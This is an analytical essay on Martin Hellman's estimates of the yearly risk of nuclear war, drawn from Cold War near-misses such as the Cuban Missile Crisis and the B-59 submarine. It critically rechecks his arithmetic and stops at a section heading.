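# Martin Hellman on nuclear near-misses and crisis escalation as evidence of risk

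## Why would a near-miss say anything about a war that has never happened?

Martin Hellman is an electrical engineer, an emeritus professor at Stanford University and a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. He argues that history already holds useful evidence about how likely a nuclear war is, although no two nuclear powers have ever fought one. The evidence comes from near-misses, events that went part of the way towards nuclear war and stopped. The best known is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

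Hellman designed the Diffie-Hellman key exchange with Whitfield Diffie and Ralph Merkle in 1976, and his work in cryptography later won him the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. He turned to nuclear weapons in about 1980, when he followed his wife into a local group that was taking up the issue, according to The Stanford Daily's *Focusing on the nuclear threat* (2010). He didn't think of putting a number on the danger until 2007. He told Stanford Magazine for *How Risky Is Deterrence?* (2008) that he had noticed some people found the risk too obvious to analyze, while others put it near zero because 63 years had passed without a world war. He made his first estimate in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), where he said nobody had published such an analysis before. In *How risky is nuclear optimism?* (2011), he urged Congress to ask the National Academies for a full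 study. He makes his case most fully in a 2021 book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, and a 2022 report, *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

### Schlesinger against McNamara

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Two former US secretaries of defense disagreed about how long anyone can rely on it. James Schlesinger said in a 2009 interview that the country would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, secretary during the Cuban crisis, said in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations." Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, treats their disagreement as quantitative.

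Schlesinger's position is reasonable if deterrence has a one in 100 million chance of failing each year, which is roughly the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike, but not if the chance is 1%. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, so even a very crude estimate could show whether he or Hellman was closer to the truth. Hellman neither needs nor claims more precision than that.

He also refuses to speak of "the probability of nuclear war", because the phrase means nothing without a period of time. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University handout for a course he taught in 2012, he points out that the same danger can be described as a chance of 0.1% each year, about 1% over ten years or about 10% over a hundred. He therefore works with the annualized probability, the chance that a war happens in a given year, and often calls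 it "the risk". He is concerned with full-scale war, meaning a large nuclear exchange rather than the use of one or a few weapons.

If the risk of war is 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 0.99, and the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Over 85 years, roughly the life expectancy of a child born today, the chance falls to 0.99^85, or about 0.43, which leaves a 57% chance of a war within the child's lifetime. (Adding up 1% eighty-five times gives 85%, which is too high because it counts a lifetime with two wars twice.) At 0.1% a year, the child's lifetime risk is about 8%.

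Hellman, a glider pilot, described a stunt in a 2008 essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The pilot dives from about 2,000 feet, skims the runway at 150 miles an hour, and uses the speed to climb again and land. Hellman calls it a "99.9% safe" maneuver and won't do it. A pilot who performs it a hundred times has about a 10% chance of dying, and will probably stop being afraid of it along the way.

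The calculation treats every year as equally dangerous, although past years plainly were not. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. But nobody can tell which future years will be the most dangerous, so he spreads the risk evenly over all of them. This is a reasonable way to estimate the risk over a lifetime, but it is little use for estimating the risk in a particular week.

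### The coin, the Concorde and the Challenger

To estimate the yearly chance of a nuclear war, Hellman starts by treating each year as the toss of a weighted coin, where heads means war and tails means none. He counts from 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, so by 2021 the coin had come up tails 66 times in a row. At the usual 95% level of confidence, that record rules out only a yearly chance above about 4.4%. Anything lower is still possible, from one in a billion, which would put us in Schlesinger's world, to 4%, which would put us firmly in McNamara's.

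Hellman compares avoiding nuclear war to a coin landing tails, and suggests looking at how the coin landed. A coin that drops flat on tails every time is probably weighted heavily towards tails, but if it sometimes wavers on its edge first, heads is more likely than the results alone suggest. It wavered in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the odds of war, by President Kennedy's later estimate, were between one in three and even. In other incidents it wavered more briefly.

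The analogy is incomplete because a coin on its edge is visibly close to heads, whereas someone has to show that a given crisis lay on a path to war. To do that, Hellman uses probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that estimates the chance of a catastrophe from the chances of the smaller failures that together produce it. The sequence of failures is called an accident chain. The method first became prominent in the 1970s, in studies of nuclear reactors.

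Hellman's example is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Before July 2000 it had never had a fatal accident, so it looked safer than any ordinary airliner. When one crashed that month, the fleet had flown so little that its loss rate rose to 11.64 aircraft per million flights, compared with zero to 1.25 for the different versions of the Boeing 737. The crash happened in four steps, and Hellman uses the French accident investigators' report to show how much was already on record about the first two.

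| Step | Evidence available before the crash |
|---|---|
| A tire bursts | 57 failures in the fleet, about one per 1,500 flights |
| The burst tire ruptures a fuel tank | 6 of the 57 failures pierced a tank |
| The leaking fuel catches fire | None from this chain on the Concorde; data from subsonic airliners and supersonic military aircraft |
| The fire brings the aircraft down | The same |

An Airbus A340 had a tire failure about once in 100,000 flights. The Concorde's rate was about 67 times that, though it fell to about 33 times in the late 1990s. More than one in ten of the Concorde's tire failures pierced a fuel tank.

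Multiplying the first two steps gives a pierced tank about once in 14,000 flights. If, for illustration, one pierced tank in ten led to a crash, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every 140,000 flights, or seven per million, which is several times the worst figure for the 737. Using the better tire record of the late 1990s roughly halves that rate, but it is still bad. An analyst could have done this calculation while the Concorde's safety record was perfect. Hellman thinks a proper assessment might well have grounded the aircraft.

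Hellman wants to treat nuclear war in the same way. Crises supply evidence about the early steps. No one has observed the later steps, so he would use evidence from related cases, as an engineer would use evidence from military jets. These cases include the failure of non-nuclear deterrence in 1914 and war games in which the players escalated to nuclear war.

The comparison is weaker than it looks in some respects, and Hellman admits part of this. A pump in a power station either works or doesn't, while crises vary in severity and depend on people's decisions at every step. There is also less evidence about crises, since the world has had only one Cuban Missile Crisis, while the Concorde investigators had 57 burst tires to count. Finally, the Concorde was chosen as an example after it crashed, and a fair test of the method would include machines with equally alarming records that never had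 a fatal accident.

Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the people in charge knew about near-misses on earlier flights but counted those flights as successes. In a 2009 essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Hellman recalls that hot gas had partly burned through the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets on some of these flights, more often in cold weather. The launch morning was unusually cold, and the engineers who had designed the booster tried to get a delay. NASA's managers pointed to the previous launches, 23 by Hellman's count, all successful. Hellman thinks that people who take comfort from the decades without nuclear war are making the same mistake.

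In 2011 he also published a diagram to explain why the danger is so hard to picture, and he updated the explanation in his 2022 report. A large circle, "The World As We Know It", contains many small circles for the conditions the world might be in, and arrows show how it moves between them as tensions rise and fall. The nuclear threshold, which is the first use of a nuclear weapon in a conflict between nuclear powers, is at one edge. A limited disaster and full-scale war lie beyond it, and an arrow leads back only from the limited disaster.

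In the diagram, no arrow runs from the middle of the large circle across the threshold, so someone who sees no way for a nuclear war to start in an ordinary year is right about that year. The world reaches the threshold in stages. Hellman's list for 1962 includes the quarrel with Castro, the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs, the American missiles in Turkey and finally the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The people who took each of these steps did not think they were running a great risk. The diagram shows why calm years are poor evidence that the world won't move towards the threshold, but its arrows have no probabilities, so it can't show how often this happens.

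Hellman puts a world with no more than 1,000 nuclear weapons at the opposite edge of the circle, and he thinks getting there would take a basic change in how people think about security. He extends the point to other technologies, tracing the risks from nuclear weapons, climate change, cyberattacks and AI to the same gap between the "godlike physical power" that technology has given humanity and behavior that is adolescent at best. He compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old with a new driver's license and a 500-horsepower Ferrari.

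### Luck or safeguards

Anyone who agrees with Schlesinger can read the same incidents as evidence that deterrence works. Every crisis so far has stopped short of nuclear war, perhaps because leaders were frightened and the systems for controlling the weapons worked.

Hellman concedes that fear of nuclear weapons has probably made dangerous moments rarer. But he thinks luck often decided how those moments ended, so he calls the situation "nuclear roulette", after Russian roulette, in which each pull of the trigger carries a one-in-six chance of disaster.

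One of Hellman's examples is the confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999. Wesley Clark, an American four-star general, gave an order that Mike Jackson, a British three-star general, thought might lead to fighting between NATO and Russian troops. Jackson refused, saying "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Jackson happened to hold the post, and Hellman reasons that because one of the two senior NATO officers was willing to take the risk, there was, as a first rough guess, a 50% chance that another man in Jackson's place would have obeyed.

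That conclusion relies heavily on the behaviour of two generals. A defender of deterrence could also reply that armies promote people partly for their judgment, and that Jackson's refusal shows the system working as intended. Hellman's other example is harder to answer. Early in the Cuban crisis Kennedy leaned towards air strikes followed by an invasion, and his military advisers kept pressing for an attack after he had changed his mind. Hellman argues that Kennedy resisted them partly because the Bay of Pigs invasion had gone so badly the year before. Without that failure, which nobody had planned as a safeguard against nuclear war, Kennedy would have been more likely, though not certain, to take their advice.

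Whether a near-miss shows luck or safety depends on what ended it. Hellman's course handout gives an example of a safeguard that worked. At Three Mile Island the reactor failed badly, but the containment vessel held in the radioactivity, as designed, and the accident caused no immediate deaths. Chernobyl had no such vessel. A containment vessel will still be there for the next accident, but the next crisis may not involve a president with a recent humiliation to learn from.

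An incident that a designed safeguard stopped is evidence both for and against Hellman's case. It shows that the early steps towards war do happen, but also that a later safeguard held. We can't tell from one success whether that safeguard works 99 times in 100 or six times in ten. If circumstance stopped the incident instead, no safeguard deserves credit, and the incident is stronger evidence for Hellman's case.

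Sorting incidents this way requires knowing in detail how each one ended, and the details can be slow to come out. Americans didn't learn until 1992 that the Soviet troops in Cuba in 1962 had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

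## How close did the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Cold War false alarms come to nuclear war?

The Americans who managed the Cuban crisis never agreed on how dangerous it had been. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. Robert McNamara, leaving the White House at the height of the crisis, feared he "might never live to see another Saturday night." But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, said in 1987 that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange."

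These men may not all have meant the same thing by "war." In his Stanford University handout, Hellman points out that the word could mean a conventional war with the Soviet Union or a full-scale nuclear one. He thinks Kennedy meant nuclear war, because the president told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone. Hellman also warns that participants sometimes had reasons to exaggerate the danger and sometimes had reasons to play it down.

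Hellman discounts Bundy and Dillon mainly because of what they didn't know. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody in Washington knew about these torpedoes or the battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. Dillon thought the United States might have to invade, and he admitted that not all the advisers knew in detail what would have followed.

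That is a good reason to distrust the low estimates, but it doesn't confirm the high ones, because Kennedy and McNamara knew no more than Bundy did. Some of what Washington didn't know would have been reassuring, including the orders Moscow was sending its commanders in Cuba.

### 27 October 1962

The worst day of the missile crisis was Saturday, 27 October, when Captain Chuck Maultsby of the US Air Force got lost over the Arctic in a U-2 spy plane and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet MiG fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters left Alaska to bring him home. Because of the crisis, the Air Force had replaced the F-102s' ordinary air-to-air missiles with nuclear ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Hellman quotes, concluded that the only remaining control on these weapons was the discipline of the pilots, each alone in his cockpit. The MiGs never reached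 Maultsby or his escorts. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, Thomas Blanton counts the flight among several possible flashpoints that top officials mostly didn't know about and certainly didn't control.

About an hour after Maultsby got lost, a Soviet missile brought down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, had told his men to fire only on his command. His deputies couldn't reach him in the short time they had and fired anyway. They believed, wrongly, that Anderson's photographs would help the Americans mount an air attack within a day or two.

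Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2. When a site did so four days later, Kennedy refused to attack it, and the military was furious. Hellman thinks he refused because killing Soviet soldiers would have put Khrushchev under the same pressure to retaliate that Kennedy felt.

Meanwhile, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line and dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine had no contact with Moscow, and sailors were fainting from the heat inside. In the account Hellman uses, the captain took the explosions for a real attack, thought a world war might already have started, and ordered his crew to arm the nuclear torpedo. Another officer talked him out of it, and the submarine surfaced.

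### How the leaders lost their room for maneuver

None of the men in these incidents was a head of government. Hellman sees a general danger in this, because an officer well down the chain of command can often start a fight without the authority to do so. The night before, a Soviet convoy had been moving a cruise missile with a 14-kiloton nuclear warhead into range of the American base at Guantánamo Bay. A truck that was not carrying the warhead fell into a ravine, killing three people, and some of the soldiers at first thought they were under attack.

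The leaders had also limited their own options with earlier warnings. On 4 September, under pressure from Congress and the press, Kennedy warned publicly that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviets put offensive missiles in Cuba. A week later Moscow warned that an attack on Cuba would unleash war. When the United States found the missiles in mid-October, Kennedy told his advisers that it made no difference whether a missile that killed you came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away, and added, "Last month I should have said we don't care."

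President Kennedy couldn't say it in October, partly because of domestic politics. Midterm elections were weeks away, and Republicans had been attacking him over Cuba. McNamara told the group on the first day that he saw no military problem, only "a domestic, political problem." A week later Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have faced impeachment if he had done less, and the president agreed.

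Hidden information made all of this worse. American forces were about to rehearse a landing against a fictional dictator called Ortsac, Castro spelled backwards, and Castro became convinced that a real invasion was coming. Because he knew about the battlefield nuclear weapons, he expected the invasion to lead to nuclear war and urged Khrushchev to strike first. The Americans who favored invading did not know about these weapons.

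However, secrecy helped once, when Kennedy persuaded newspapers to hold the story for about a week. In that time he moved from favoring air strikes to favoring a blockade. Hellman doubts that today's media would wait that long.

### "More than 10%"

From all this Hellman concludes that humanity wouldn't have much chance of surviving ten crises like the one in 1962. He therefore puts the chance that such a crisis, once under way, ends in full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%. At exactly 10%, the chance of surviving ten crises would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 20% it would be about 11%. So his conclusion suggests that he has in mind a figure some way above 10%.

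Hellman's earlier estimate was more cautious. In his 2012 handout, he divided the path to war into four steps. For the last two, he gave a crisis like Cuba a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that first use a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war, for a combined chance of 1% to 25%. He explained that he had chosen a low range for the last step to avoid seeming alarmist, but in his 2021 chapter he said he now aims for accuracy instead. The bottom of his combined range has risen from 1% to 10%.

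Hellman also says that the submarine incident alone is enough to justify the estimate. In the 2021 chapter he put the chance that the crew would use the torpedo at roughly 25%. For the chance of full-scale war to reach 10%, a nuclear attack on American warships would have to lead to full-scale war at least 40% of the time. With his 2012 range for that step, the submarine incident contributes between 2.5% and 12.5%. It can justify the estimate on its own only if the 25% is about right and the chance of escalation after the first use is near the top of his 2012 range.

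### What happened aboard B-59?

Hellman gets 25% by assuming that two officers had to agree to fire and that each had an independent 50% chance of wanting to. Some accounts have three officers, two of them in favor, and for that case he cubes two-thirds to get about 30%. He adds that the assumption that all the officers had to agree needs careful examination.

The story of the captain's order first came from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on B-59. The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published it in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified records, calls Orlov's depiction of the order controversial and has presented it alongside other submariners' recollections. The captain in all the accounts is Valentin Savitsky. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's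 chief of staff, usually gets the credit for stopping him.

| Witness | Position | What he described |
|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Radio intercept officer on B-59 | While submerged, Savitsky orders the nuclear torpedo made ready, then consults Arkhipov and a political officer and decides to surface |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | After surfacing, searchlights blind Savitsky, who can't give any orders; no mention of a nuclear torpedo |
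| Ryurik Ketov | Captain of a different submarine, B-4 | After surfacing, Savitsky calls for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo; Arkhipov calls him back |
| Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov | Torpedo officer and navigator on B-59 | Savitsky gives the order once under water and again after surfacing |

Arkhipov was the only one of these men who saw what happened on the conning tower. In his *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) described American planes flying just above the submarine with searchlights on, firing their cannon past it. He suggested, only as a possibility, that the captain could have dived by instinct, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it.

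His silence about the torpedo isn't strong evidence that there was no order. He was angry that a newspaper had published the story in 1995 and called the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The submarine commanders had also left the incident out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962. The National Security Archive takes his talk as implicit confirmation that something like it happened.

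In the historian Serhii Plokhy's reconstruction of the second order, an American plane dropped flares to light the scene for its cameras, and Savitsky took them for an attack. He rushed below, shouting for the torpedo. The signal officer tried to follow and got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight. Meanwhile Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signaling an apology and canceled the order.

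The accounts differ on how far the order got. In Ketov's version, it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. According to a summary of Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly* in Peace News, a campaign newspaper, the crew closed the torpedo tube doors afterwards, which suggests that preparations had begun.

Something frightening probably happened on B-59, since several men from the brigade remember an order. But later research undermines the basis for Hellman's 25% figure. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that Plokhy doesn't confirm that the officers held a vote. Even if they did, one officer was calming the other down, so their choices were hardly independent. If the order came after surfacing, the outcome depended on a few seconds of panic, a blocked hatch and a man who happened to be looking the right way. That makes the outcome sound more like luck,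 but it gives no way to calculate a probability, so the 25% is best read as a placeholder.

### Who could have fired the weapons in Cuba?

The battlefield weapons are better documented. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads that left Cuba on 1 December 1962: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. American analysts had photographed a Luna launcher by 25 October but discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads. They mistook the cruise missiles for ordinary coastal defense weapons.

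Soviet officers in Cuba couldn't launch the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow. They could physically launch the tactical ones, but whether they were allowed to is disputed. In September the defense ministry drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use them if the Americans attacked and he lost contact with Moscow, but the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same permission orally before they left for Cuba.

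Historians whom Hellman quotes in the handout say the Soviet leadership came close on 22 October to authorizing Pliyev to use the tactical weapons against a landing. Malinovsky persuaded them to wait. Five days later, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV* (the two men's code names), Malinovsky (1962) cabled Pliyev to "categorically confirm" that he could not use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. The historian Mark Kramer (1995) concludes that Pliyev never had that authority during the crisis.

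Kramer's reading looks right for the critical days. Hellman replies that Pliyev was able to use the weapons without authority, and might well have done so if American troops had come ashore. The downing of Anderson's U-2 supports Hellman, since Pliyev's deputies broke a standing order by firing on it. But firing an air defense missile at a spy plane is a much smaller step than starting a nuclear war, and it can be done in minutes. The nuclear warheads in Cuba were not attached to their missiles, although Hellman describes them as readily accessible. The National Security Archive still expects that Soviet forces would have used them immediately against a landing.

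All of this depends on an American invasion, and nobody can say how likely that was. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were still recommending air attack followed by invasion on 28 October, and military readiness to invade peaked in mid-November. Kennedy's staff had prepared a version of his television speech announcing that air strikes had taken place. But Kennedy had also spent more than a week exploring a trade for the American missiles in Turkey. The hidden weapons make Bundy's 1% look too low, but they don't show that 10% is a minimum. Someone who thinks Kennedy would have kept refusing to invade could reasonably choose a figure below 10%.

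### A false alarm and a frightening exercise

Hellman's 2022 report lists eleven other dangerous Cold War events. He thinks none of them was nearly as dangerous as the Cuban crisis, but that each could have started a chain of actions and reactions leading to a similar crisis. Most are political or military confrontations, such as the standoff between Soviet and American tanks in Berlin in 1961. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces. The only false alarm on the list occurred on 9 November 1979.

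Hellman takes the story from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary. It runs as follows:

1. Someone mistakenly loads military exercise tapes into the warning computer, which then shows a Soviet attack.
2. At three in the morning General William Odom telephones Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and reports 220 missiles on their way.
3. Brzezinski decides that the United States must hit back. He tells Odom to confirm that the Strategic Air Command is launching its bombers.
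4. Odom calls again. The number is now 2,200, an all-out attack.
5. A minute before Brzezinski means to telephone Carter, Odom calls a third time. Other warning systems show no launches.

Brzezinski hadn't woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour.

Gates wasn't in the room, and Brzezinski was alone, so the account depends on Brzezinski's memory as Gates retold it many years later. The exact minute is therefore uncertain. Even if the account is accurate, the alarm ended well short of war. Carter had not yet heard about the reported attack, let alone decided how to respond, and bombers that have taken off can turn back. The alarm ended after a comparison with independent sensors, which was a deliberate safeguard, unlike the blocked hatch on B-59.

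Brzezinski's reaction is worrying because he was ready to recommend retaliation based on two telephone calls, in a month with no major crisis between the superpowers. Six weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. If the same error had occurred during a confrontation, officials would already have half expected an attack and might have been slower to believe the sensors that showed nothing.

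The same worry lies behind the argument over Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that simulated the release of all the alliance's nuclear weapons. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad. President Reagan's "Star Wars" speech on missile defense had alarmed Moscow that spring, and in September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Gates called the exercise "one of the potentially most dangerous episodes of the Cold War." He wrote that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, seemed fixated on the idea of an American nuclear strike, perhaps under cover of a routine exercise. Kramer, the historian who doubts that Pliyev had authority to fire, dismisses such claims as "a mere myth."

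Hellman includes Able Archer because of this disagreement and suspects there is some truth on both sides. The main question is what Soviet leaders believed that week. Gates's evidence shows that Andropov feared an attack disguised as an exercise, but not that he or his generals mistook Able Archer for an attack or came close to acting on that belief. Able Archer is therefore weaker evidence than the 1979 alarm, when at least one senior official believed missiles were coming.

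### War games that went nuclear

Hellman draws some of his evidence about the last steps to full-scale war from war games. His main example is Proud Prophet, which the United States ran in June 1983 using real top-secret war plans. The secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took part. Paul Bracken, a professor involved in the game, later described how it ended. The American side made limited nuclear strikes, expecting the Soviets to come to their senses and accept a ceasefire. The Soviet side responded with an enormous salvo, and the Americans retaliated in kind. In the game, the first exchanges killed half a billion people, and at least as many more would have died from radiation and starvation.

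Hellman adds two later cases. In 2004 a US Air Force war game escalated out of control, surprising both the players and the people running it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote that it was one of a series of such games, though they don't mention nuclear weapons in the passage Hellman quotes. In a 2018 speech General John Hyten, who then commanded America's nuclear forces, described a game that ended "bad," meaning in global nuclear war.

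These games are useful for testing a plan because they can reveal real flaws in it. According to Bracken, the players in Proud Prophet were sane people who faithfully carried out the existing American strategy, and it failed because the other side didn't respond as the strategy assumed.

War games are much less useful for estimating a probability. The players' families aren't in danger, and in an American game a Soviet attack presumably reflects an American's guess about what Moscow would do. Organizers may also choose scenarios that push players towards the decisions they want to study. The military keeps most results secret, so we don't know how many games ended quietly for each one that ended in disaster. Hellman would like more of them declassified, which would at least help us count how many ended each way.

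Real decisions can also depart from plans and orders, toward either restraint or escalation. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy had a plan to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2. A player who followed that plan would have bombed the site, but Kennedy didn't. Pliyev's deputies fired that day despite orders to hold their fire.

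## What yearly risk does Hellman calculate, and does the arithmetic hold?

To calculate a yearly risk, Hellman has to estimate how often major crises happen, as well as how dangerous they are. A major crisis here is a confrontation between nuclear powers as dangerous as that of October 1962. In 2008 he multiplied four estimates along a path from a quarrel over Cuba to full-scale war, and got between 0.02% and 0.5% a year for wars that start that way. By 2020 he preferred a shorter argument that covers full-scale war from any cause. He rejected 10% a year as too high and 0.1% as too low, and so settled on about 1%. The Cuban crisis alone supports that figure only if the risk it posed was well above his minimum estimate of 10%.

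### The 2008 calculation

Hellman was working alone in 2008, so he kept the problem small by counting only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. He started with initiating events, which are events that could start a major crisis whether or not they do. His Stanford University handout names three in the fifty years from 1960:

- The United States put nuclear missiles in Turkey, starting in 1961. This helped bring on the 1962 crisis.
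- In the 1980s President Reagan threatened to blockade Cuba again, to stop arms reaching rebels in El Salvador. Lifting the original blockade had been part of the deal that removed the Soviet missiles.
- In the 2000s the United States planned a missile defense system in Eastern Europe, and Russia objected strongly.

Hellman then multiplies the estimates. Each estimate after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of an event given that the previous event has happened.

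| Step | Hellman's estimate | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| An initiating event occurs | 3 in 50 years | 6% a year |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% a year |
| The crisis crosses the nuclear threshold | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% a year |
| Full-scale war follows | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% a year |

Over a 78-year life, the yearly risk in the last line comes to between 1.5% and one in three. Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every war that starts some other way, but it is one only if the four estimates are sound. He also compares the risk with that of a modern nuclear plant, which should fail catastrophically less than once in a million years. By that standard, the risk equals that of living among 200 to 5,000 such plants.

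In his 2021 chapter, Hellman says that he used a range of 1% to 50% for the third step in 2008. The 1% looks like a slip for 10%. When he summarized his result in May 2008, he gave it as 0.02% to 0.5% a year, and starting the third step at 1% would have lowered the bottom of that result to 0.002%. A news report, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), also gives 10% to 50% for the step, as does *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018). The 1% was McGeorge Bundy's estimate, which Hellman considered and set aside.

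Hellman multiplies three initiating events in fifty years by one crisis in three events, which gives one crisis in fifty years, or 2% a year. If he had found six initiating events, he would have started with 12% a year and a one-in-six chance of a crisis, and still reached 2%. His choice of events, which looks like the most arbitrary part of the method, therefore makes no difference to the 2%, which depends only on there having been one crisis in fifty years. Baum and colleagues argue that he should have used ranges for the first two steps as well, because history could easily have gone differently, and they are right about the number of crises.

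This result is also lower than the figure Hellman is known for. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote him as putting the risk "from all sources" at about 1% a year. If crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis account for at most 0.5%, routes to war that he had not analyzed must account for at least half of the total, and nearly all of it if the low end of his range is right.

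### Ruling out 10% and 0.1%

Hellman changed his method partly on the advice of James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Scouras told him that an order-of-magnitude estimate, one to the nearest power of ten, would suit a first study better, and that a full risk analysis would need great care to avoid bias. Hellman now thinks that estimating fewer numbers leaves less room for error. He has merged the first two steps into a single rate of major crises, which doesn't change the result because the number of initiating events cancels out.

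In the new argument, Hellman first supposes that the risk is 10% a year. In 2020 he put the chance of getting through sixty years without a war at less than one in 500, which is 0.9^60. In 2022 he made it one in 400, because he treated wars as random events that can happen at any moment instead of giving each year a single chance of war. At 10% a year we would expect six wars in sixty years, and the chance of seeing none is e^−6, or about 0.0025. By either calculation, 10% is almost surely too high.

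Next he supposes that the risk is 0.1% a year, which means the world could expect to continue as it is for about 1,000 years. There was one major crisis in the 66 years to 2021, and at that rate there would be about fifteen in 1,000 years. Hellman thinks at least one of the fifteen would probably end in nuclear war, so 0.1% is too low. That leaves 1%, which as an order-of-magnitude estimate covers roughly 0.3% to 3%. Over a child's 85-year lifetime, a risk of one-third of a percent a year gives a 25% chance of nuclear war, and 3% a year gives 92%.

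Hellman uses the 1,000-year period only to picture what a yearly rate means now. Some readers object that the world will change beyond recognition in that time, but he replies, correctly, that this is irrelevant. Sixty miles an hour likewise describes how fast a car is going now, even if nobody plans to drive it for an hour.

Hellman also reports that he has informally polled about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed that a yearly risk of 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. William Perry, a former defense secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, told him in 2021 that he agreed with the 1% estimate. Perry's opinion carries some weight, but the poll mostly shows that 1% sounds reasonable to people.

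### Does 1% follow?

The case against 10% is strong. The case against 0.1% depends on how dangerous each crisis is, and here the arithmetic works against Hellman. One crisis in 66 years is a rate of about 1.5% a year. Multiplying that by different estimates of the danger gives the following:

| Chance that a major crisis ends in full-scale war | Yearly risk from such crises |
|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 0.015% |
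| 10% (Hellman's minimum) | 0.15% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.5% |
| 50% (Kennedy's higher figure) | 0.76% |
| 66% | 1% |

At 10% per crisis the yearly risk is 0.15%, and the nearest power of ten is 0.1%, the figure Hellman rejects. His statement about the fifteen crises is still correct. At 10% each, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^15, or about 21%, so a war is likely. But this shows only that the true figure is somewhat above 0.1%, not that it is nearer to 1%. The yearly risk reaches 0.3%, the bottom of his range, only if each major crisis carries about a 20% risk. Kennedy's odds are high enough, if he meant full-scale nuclear war. Hellman did write "greater than 10%," so he may have had a figure like 20% in mind, but then he needs to defend it.

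Alternatively, lesser crises could make up the difference. Hellman suggests adding them to the model, and his 2021 chapter lists six from the previous two decades: the September 11 attacks, the invasion of Iraq, the Georgia war, NATO's attack on Libya, the Ukraine crisis of 2014 and Russian meddling in the 2016 American election. To raise the total from 0.15% to 1% a year, these crises would need an average risk of nearly 3% each, which seems too high for Libya. To raise it to 0.3%, they would need about 0.5% each, which is easier to believe, though nobody has measured it. False alarms could also add to the yearly risk.

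One crisis is also a very small sample. At the usual 95% level of confidence, one crisis in 66 years is compatible with a true rate from about 0.04% to 8% a year. Major crises could come as rarely as once in 2,600 years, if the twentieth century was very unlucky to have one, or as often as every twelve years, if we have been lucky to have only one. If each crisis has a 10% chance of leading to war, the yearly risk of war from this source could be anything from 0.004% to 0.8%.

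So Hellman's evidence doesn't establish 1%, and a careful reader could prefer 0.1%. The evidence is much stronger against Schlesinger's view, which Hellman thought would be reasonable if the risk were about one in 100 million a year. Even 0.004% is nearly 4,000 times that. If we use Bundy's 1% per crisis instead, the lowest figure is still almost 400 times that.

### Have leaders learned from 1962?

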